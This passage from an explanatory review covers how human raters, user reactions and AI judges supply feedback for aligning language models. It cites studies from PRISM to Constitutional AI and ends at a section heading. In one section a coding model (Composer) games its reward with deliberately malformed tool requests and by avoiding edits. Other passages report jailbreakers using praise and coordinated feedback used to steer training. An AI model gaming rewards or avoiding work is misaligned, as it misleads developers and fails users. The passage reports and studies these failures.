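All these results depend on who answers the questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots. Participants could discuss anything in a third of the conversations, something important to them in another third, and something controversial in the rest. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants scored each answer. The study covered 21 models available in late 2023.

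Model rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model placed seven positions higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation may come from differences in what people talked about, because the topic also affected the rankings. But people still disagreed about the answers when they asked the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

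The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The choice of 100 men from the American sample tended to be worse for Americans as a whole than the choice of 100 representative people. The choice of 100 white Americans was slightly better for the population as a whole than that of a representative group, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the models they saw.

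PRISM was unusually broad, but all its participants spoke English and did paid online work, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Rankings from samples of 100 people also differed noticeably by chance.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, some more traditional or more secular, others stressing security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone would not be enough to predict which answer someone wanted.

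The 21 models they tested were much more alike. In English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. This figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out cases where a participant chose an ordinary answer from a Llama model over the specially written ones.

### Raters can choose only from what they see

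Because models give similar answers, developers can learn only a limited amount from any group of raters. If someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, a rater's choice between them doesn't show which kind the rater prefers. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues had models write four answers in the usual way, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

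They then trained models to favour each kind of value, using prompts from PRISM and an AI judge in place of human raters. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models won about half of their comparisons with the original model, which is what they would be expected to win without any training. With the more varied sets, they won around 70% to 90%. Because the same AI judge chose the training data and scored the results, these win rates measure whether a model can learn a preference from the data, not whether people would like the outcome.

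The team used varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question. With only one rater per prompt, they couldn't tell disagreement between raters from differences between prompts.

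Forcing people to pick one answer can also create a false impression of disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. The 79% alone therefore does not show that people agreed on particular answers.

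### What would each remedy require?

The proposed remedies differ mainly in the data they add to pooled comparisons.

| Remedy | Additional data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | None | Detects disagreement but not which side has more at stake |
| NLHF | None | Can't recover strength that the choices do not reveal |
| Willingness to pay | A price for each comparison | Prices are hard to compare between people |
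| Group-aware training | The group of every rater and every user | Disagreement within groups remains |
| Publicly drafted principles | Written statements and a way to reconcile them | General principles may not match people's specific choices |

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues that uses bell curves, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

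Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Training can estimate the spread without knowing who made each choice. An answer that some raters love and others reject will beat strong rivals surprisingly often and also lose to weak ones, and a wide spread fits this record better than any single score.

Developers can then favour answers that still score well when judged unfavourably. Suppose one answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first scores higher on average, but its 1st-percentile score is −2.7, compared with 1.0 for the second.

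Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. A distributional model did so in 13% when the researchers used the 1st percentile, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They did not train a chatbot with either reward model. The same caution could do harm in the Pell Grant case, because a model that avoided contested answers would be even more likely to leave out the grant if opinions on it were divided.

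A model trained with information about groups can give different answers to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates the potential gain with two equally large groups, each of which gets 1 unit of benefit from its preferred answer and none from the other answer. Any policy that treats everyone the same provides half a unit on average, while a policy given each person's group can provide a full unit.

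Their method handles people who belong to several groups at once. It keeps a separate mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes that apply to a user, and updates them after that user's comparison. The goal is that no group's members would clearly prefer any single fixed mix to the answers they got. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the worst-served group would have given that group 8% more benefit than the method did. With NLHF, the figure was 28%.

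The accuracy for a group depends on how many of its members give feedback. To reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population, developers need about 100 times as many comparisons in total. They also have to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, during training and when the model is in use. Nationality would be a poor choice on many questions, because people within each country differed so much in Meta's survey. Adapting to each user avoids broad categories but needs more data about each person.

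Publicly drafted principles replace some judgements of particular answers with general statements about how a model should behave. A written constitution made up of these principles can guide an AI judge during training. Kirk and colleagues asked every PRISM participant to write such a statement, and many mentioned factual accuracy, professionalism and avoiding harm. But the qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Someone also has to decide what to do when principles conflict, and how a principle such as avoiding harm applies to a particular request.

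### One standard or several?

The case for a common standard is strongest on matters of fact. A model that told each group what that group already believed about vaccines would satisfy more people but leave some of them misinformed. PRISM participants largely agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average.

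A common standard can also protect people who take no part in the conversation. Kirk and colleagues question whether all feedback is legitimate, since people may want things that harm them or conflict with others' interests. Giving more weight to strong feelings, as the opening example might suggest, has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that stronger feelings counted for more. Even Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who want models to learn a wider range of values, do not recommend releasing models trained towards only one of those values.

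But a common standard still has to be based on someone's choices, and in the PRISM experiment the outcome depended on who chose. When people want different things and nobody else is affected, as with religious or secular comfort after a death, there seems to be little reason for the larger group to decide for everyone. Averaging their preferences might produce a reply that neither group finds comforting.

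Common rules could reasonably cover facts and harm to others, with variation allowed in tone and personal values. Some questions don't fit neatly into either category. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Raters who must choose between an answer that gives 1957 and one that gives 1963 will appear to disagree, although one answer explaining both dates could satisfy them all.

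## Can users' conversations supply the feedback?

People who use a chatbot react to its answers without being paid to. They press a thumbs-up button, rephrase a question, point out an error, or keep the code that the model wrote. These reactions could ease several limits of paid rating because they are plentiful, concern a model in current use, and come from the people it is meant to help. But users are normally trying to get something done, and few set out to grade an answer, so developers have to work out what each reaction means.

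### What users reveal

Some feedback is explicit, such as a rating or an emoji attached to an answer, but most is implicit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort implicit complaints into four kinds, following an earlier study. A user may rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it, or ask for something it left out. A code editor can also record whether a programmer keeps the model's edit.

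Researchers outside the large companies rely heavily on a few open collections of conversations. WildChat holds more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd requests. WildFeedback is a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections and revisions.

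Estimates of how often people give feedback differ widely, even for WildChat alone. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found complaints in 17% of follow-up messages and praise in 1%. The figures in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) work out at 36% and 2%. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them, but their sample contained unusually long conversations, which tend to be the ones where something went wrong. The studies also distinguish complaints from new requests differently. If someone receives a plot and asks for a label on the y-axis, the first plot may have been inadequate, or the person may have thought of an improvement.

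AI models do this sorting in all the large studies, but not always well. When GPT-4o-mini labeled whole conversations, it chose the same detailed category as Liu and colleagues for only 49% of messages.

### A reward model trained on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions to Meta AI, their company's chatbot. Users can hold a finger on an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts because their meaning is clear and because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation doesn't show that a model that earned more hearts would keep more users.

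The researchers took a million answers, labelled those that had received a heart 1 and the rest 0, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate the probability of a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers naturally receive one, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. To prevent this, the researchers raised the share of hearts in the data to 10%. For an ideal classifier, this multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every answer, which raises the scores without changing their order. A 0 is weak evidence that an answer is bad, because most good answers get no reaction either.

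Even so, the scores predicted behaviour well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, learned from annotators' comparisons and weighted 0.7 and 0.3. A third reward, for predicted hearts, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. Compared with the version with a weight of 0, the one with 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and the one with 0.3 received 28% more. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

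Despite this gain, scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the answers became noticeably more bubbly. When the reward for hearts was too strong, the model kept adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The live test also measured success by the reaction that training had rewarded, much like the tests that failed to expose OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The increase in hearts may therefore reflect a warmer tone more than better help.

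### A reward model trained on replies

Written replies are far more common than hearts, and they can show how bad an answer was. Peng and colleagues had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort WildChat users' replies into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They discarded the unclear middle level, which left 186,000 answers labelled from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 90%, 60% and 10% give 2.6. Because the labels are satisfaction levels rather than choices between two answers, scores can be compared across prompts.

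The results were good but uneven. On a test of whether reward models can ignore misleading style, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. When the researchers used it for online DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when they used a conventional reward model.

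A small number of bad labels had a large effect on safety. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. A 4-billion-parameter reward model ranked the justified refusal higher in 28.5% of test cases without the correction and 90.4% with it. But the correction also made the reward model favor refusals too much. On harmless requests, it ranked the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. Han and colleagues found the same bias against refusals in the data on hearts. Filtering barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

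### Rewriting the answer that drew the complaint

A score leaves out any explanation of what a better answer would contain. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used such explanations directly. When a user asked for more detail, for instance, the model rewrote its previous answer to address the request. The two answers then formed a pair for DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred one.

Many requests receive no follow-up, so the team developed a second method for them. An AI model summarises a person's earlier conversations into a short description of their preferences, such as a liking for numbers and statistics. Online DPO then trains the policy on the person's requests, using a reward model that takes this description as input.

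The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways on requests from WildChat. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers. As a result, the users' complaints were about the answers that had been replaced. For the test, OpenAI's o3 read each user's history and compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained model's answers.

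| Training | Fit with the user's preferences | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 61.0% | 51.3% |

Feedback and user histories both helped, but the model would have improved a lot without them. About 70% of the overall gain from rewriting remained when the rewriting model had not seen the feedback. Histories helped most with tailoring answers to each user. On AlpacaEval, which does not test for an individual user's preferences, the model's win rate was 77.9% when the reward model used histories and 77.0% when it did not. Ten human evaluators preferred each of the new models to the original Llama over 70% of the time.

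The method also depended on conventional preference data. The team used an existing reward model to discard rewrites that were no better than the originals, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filter, the gains shrank from around 20 points to about 3.

The number of users mattered too. A model trained on a few interactions from each of 1,268 people did better than one trained on the same amount of data from 10 people. Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models when they compared two datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. This gives user conversations an advantage over paid rating, in which a small group often supplies most of the judgements.

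### Comparing the model with itself

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies without rewrites, reward models or labels. A model can usually improve an answer after reading the user's reply, so the method, a form of self-distillation, trains it to respond from the start as it would have after reading that reply.

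Take a conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. The training program runs the model over the existing answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with o added as a future message that should guide the answer. It then compares the two probabilities of each token:

advantage of token i = log(π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i))

Here y_i is the i-th token of the answer and y_<i is the tokens before it. The advantage is positive if the token is more likely given the user's message than without it. As in PPO, training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

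In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects to the extra words. If reading the objection lowers the model's probability for the comma after "YES" from 0.8 to 0.1, the comma's advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.1. If it raises the probability of "YES" from 0.60 to 0.66, the advantage of "YES" is 0.1. Training then discourages the model from continuing after "YES" but leaves the correct part of the answer almost untouched, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer.

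The model must be instructed to treat the message as guidance. If it treated the message as evidence about what the earlier answer had been, the complaint would make the long answer more likely, because long answers provoke that complaint. When the next message is about something else, the two probabilities are similar and the model learns almost nothing, so irrelevant replies do fairly little harm.

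The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The hard prompts are mostly about mathematics and programming.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9% → 46.1% | 81.9% → 83.2% | 9.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% → 51.9% | 83.9% → 85.0% | 14.0% → 15.5% |
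| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3% → 35.2% | 80.2% → 80.6% | 2.4% → 2.4% |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4% → 51.8% | 80.2% → 80.4% | 1.7% → 2.0% |

The improvements are small except for Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval, and that model got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's reply. The answers in the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were learning from older systems' mistakes instead of their own. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%.

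The choice of conversations also mattered. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the WildFeedback selection, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7% on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4%.

### One person's wish or everyone's?

The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues had an AI model play a user who liked concise, casual summaries written for beginners. Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. These results show how fast a model can adapt under easy conditions, since the AI model that played the user also judged the summaries, and real people are less consistent.

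The same speed becomes a problem if a developer trains one model for everybody. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to treat this as a correction might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the complaints the researchers had collected as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

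*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two kinds of feedback within a single message. Suppose a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. Every good answer needs the right fact, so the correction trains the component that sets the model's default behaviour. Only some good answers use an analogy, so that request trains a second component, which reads each finished answer and may suggest a refinement. The poem request trains neither. Both components are small sets of parameters added to the same unchanged model. The model sorts the feedback itself, so if it mistakes one user's preference for a correction, that preference becomes default behaviour for everyone.

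### Is the signal too noisy?

Liu and colleagues doubted that users' complaints help much in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace those that users had complained about, sometimes from scratch and sometimes using the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on sets of 20,000 new answers.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, replacements based on WildChat complaints raised Vicuna's score to 6.86, compared with 6.38 for replacements written from scratch. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, both models scored lower with the complaints than without them (23.4 versus 28.0 for Vicuna, and 31.8 versus 51.7 for Mistral). One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench questions already specify what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

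Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice this. To get mistakes with known corrections, they had an AI model insert errors into each of 500 good answers in four ways. One error removed a condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that should apply to every user.

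| Answers | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test, even a message that said only that something was wrong raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 60%.

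The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better in the cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time when the large model had written both versions, and 54% when the small model had. Otherwise it preferred the unfixed answer or declared a tie. It seemed to be swayed by improvements in style. AI judges also did worse on problems that a model could not fix without help. If users notice faults that AI models miss, a developer who relies on an AI judge to test user feedback will tend to underrate the feedback.

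The evidence is much stronger for the inserted errors than for the real complaints. An AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. The AI model also judged the real complaints by whether the answer had addressed them, and a model that has read a complaint can easily address it whether or not the answer improves for anyone else.

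The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed personal wishes first, then tested whether a model could repair the answer a user had complained about. They did not train a model, though they expect the result to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues trained a model on all the complaints and tested it on new questions. A complaint can be very useful for repairing one answer and still teach a model a bad general habit. The modest gains in the self-distillation experiment suggest that training on complaints can work, but several of those scores also came from AI judges.

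### Training on live users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor uses a fast version of this idea to train Composer, its programming model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's parameters, runs tests to catch serious regressions, and releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data is on-policy, which would not be possible with weekly deliveries from paid raters.

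In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The company does not give the starting rates or the number of users, so these small changes are hard to assess. Edits that users keep are still better evidence than hearts, because programmers have reason to remove code that doesn't work, although they can miss bugs in the code they keep.

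Composer also learned to exploit faults in the reward. The training program discarded examples in which the model made a malformed request to use a tool, such as a command to read a file. Failed attempts lowered the reward but discarded examples did not, so the model learned to make malformed requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these requests as failures. The model later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

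Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. This holds only if the reward captures what users want. It did not in either example, and the developers had to find the fault themselves. They expect feedback to become rarer as the model takes on tasks lasting hours, but clearer, since users will be judging finished work.

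### Polite, unusual and hostile users

Most people never react to most answers, so a few users can have a large influence. If a tenth of users react ten times as often as everyone else, they supply 53% of the reactions. The hearts on Meta AI came disproportionately from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mainly from people who use it in those ways. WildChat's users are also unusual, because they gave up privacy in return for free access.

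Praise can also reward bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these conversations and saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model and used encouragement to push it further. Training that treated all praise as a good sign would help these users.

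An organised group could do more damage. At Meta's rate, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, so adding 500 coordinated hearts would make them a third of the total. A developer could limit each account's influence, but attackers can open more accounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot tell harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

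Even friendly feedback can do harm. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that shopped in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts labeled successful. When the labels came from the true results, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In another version, a separate small model labeled the attempts based on the simulated shopper's reaction. In three of five runs, the shopping model's score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because the labeling model had labeled attempts successful when the shopper only said a polite goodbye. One shopper had warmly thanked the shopping model for trying, although it had bought nothing.

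Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, because they had too few training examples, even though nearly all of those were still good. In a customer-service test, the problem was harder to solve because customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved had failed.

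The model was very small, AI models and scripts played the users, and a single mistaken example could ruin a training run. A company that trains a large model on thousands of reactions at a time should not see such sudden failures. But customers who can't see the result will give misleading feedback to a large model too, and adding more of these customers will not help.

### Who holds the conversations?

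The company that runs a popular product sees its users' reactions first and can test a new model on those users. Meta could test three versions of its chatbot on a million prompts each, and Cursor can repeat its cycle several times a day. Outsiders have mostly had to use conversations with much older models. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite a weaker one's answers partly because they had no logs from newer models. Since old answers lose value for training, a large public archive cannot replace a smaller stream of current reactions.

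This gap also limits what outsiders can check. Han and colleagues published the correlation between their reward model's scores and users' heart reactions but removed the underlying numbers. Only Meta can repeat that experiment, whereas anyone can repeat the ones that used WildChat. Voluntary sharing could narrow the gap a little. The ShareLM collection, from which Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their real complaints, combines open datasets and offers a plugin through which people can contribute their own chats.

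Consent is clearest in projects of this kind, where people take part in order to share their conversations. People use commercial products to get help with something else. In its account of its training, Cursor does not mention how users agree to the training or whether they can decline. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance wherever developers learn from interactions.

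Users who agree to share a chat may not be agreeing to everything a developer can do with it. Personal descriptions like those Jin and colleagues generated combine many conversations into a profile the user never wrote. A user who pastes in a colleague's email also shares the colleague's words. Removing names helps, but Liu and colleagues still list leaks of private information among the risks of training on people's dialogues.

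Developers could avoid collecting users' reactions by training the model on each user's own phone or laptop, which is the setting Kongsilp had in mind. But the model would have to be small and would learn from one person's few reactions, and Kongsilp's shopping model got worse under those conditions.

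## How far can AI judges and automatic checks replace people?

Developers have three main substitutes for a paid rater. They can ask an AI model which of two answers is better, have a program check whether an answer is correct, or have an AI model mark an answer against written criteria. All three are much cheaper per judgement. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI judgement costs less than one cent. But people still have to write the principles, tests or criteria, and they often supply part of the data.

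### Constitutional AI

AI feedback (RLAIF) got its name from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to train a chatbot to handle harmful requests without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training then went as follows:

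1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The program picks a principle at random, and the model criticises its own answer in light of it, for example by pointing out that this invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt.
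4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle.
6. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

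In step 5 the program records the probability the judge assigns to each choice, not just its pick. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6.

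| Training data | From people | From AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | 0 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |

People therefore still made 43% of the comparisons. The helpful model in step 1 had also learned from human feedback.

Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. However, the researchers had told these workers to prefer answers that explained the chatbot's objection over answers that dodged the question. The workers who had earlier supplied the human judgements had not received this instruction and often favoured evasive answers. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI model judges harm better than people given the same instructions.

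Changing the instructions is much easier with an AI judge than with human raters. After too much training, one chatbot trained with an AI judge became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions. The researchers rewrote some of the judge's principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human raters, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

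### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Anthropic's reward model mixed the two kinds of feedback, so the experiment could not show how well each would work alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared them directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. A large model judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a small model on either the large model's judgements or people's. Human evaluators then assessed the results.

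| Test | After SFT only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone.

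The AI judge agreed with people on up to 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the earlier summarising project. But they tested the AI judge only on pairs of summaries where the human rater had been confident, and those were probably easier to judge.

A less accurate judge was still useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of summaries, but a model trained on its labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time. This could happen if many of the judge's errors were random.

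AI judges also help keep feedback current as the model changes, because they can score each new answer during training, which human raters are too slow to do. In another version of the experiment, the judge scored these answers from 1 to 10, without a reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge.

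These were 2023 models doing fairly short tasks, and the researchers still wrote the judge's instructions and used human comparisons to find the wording that worked best.

### Using people to guide AI judges

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a team at Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, where AI models had produced many of the preference labels. In an early test, training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the team's initial one.

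The researchers then combined human and AI checking. In the first stage, people verified a set of comparisons, and the team tested a reward model on them. For each pair the model got wrong, a program found up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Several AI models labelled those pairs after reading similar examples that people had labelled. The team ran this cycle eight times and built up about a million pairs. In the second stage, the reward models and AI judges sorted the remaining pairs without human help. The final set contained 26 million pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

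To measure what people had contributed, the team ran separate experiments on the first of the eight rounds. Filtering the pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised their result by a further 0.9 points.

| Who checked the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
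| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| People who also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| People who could also use search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Unaided people therefore added little. Their gain of 0.4 may be chance, because the sets of pairs that the team used for this experiment had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. The large gain came from people who could look up facts and have an AI assistant run code, although the rules did not let them leave the whole decision to the assistant. The researchers call this human annotation, but it was partly AI work. They also suggest that AI filtering may have done so little because the AI judges were weak, so better judges might narrow the difference.

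### Which comparisons need a person?

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, looked for the comparisons on which human judgement is most valuable. They collected about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and GPT-4, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the human and GPT-4 labels. They then fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's RewardBench score from the kinds of comparison that have human labels, such as those with long prompts or similar answers. This let them assess many new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and they used the one with the highest predicted score.

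The best mixtures of human and AI labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than either kind alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), a summary of the work, reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels was enough to beat the fully human version of the team's dataset. If a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs one cent, labeling 10,000 comparisons with that mixture would cost about $3,800 instead of $10,000.

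On other benchmarks, the mixtures improved best-of-n results by only 2% to 3%. This smaller gain may be a better guide to the real benefit, because the researchers chose the mixtures for their predicted RewardBench scores. The formula also must be trained on comparisons that have both kinds of label, although it worked on other datasets too.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that easy comparisons may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for AI models.

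### Are people noisy and AI judges biased?

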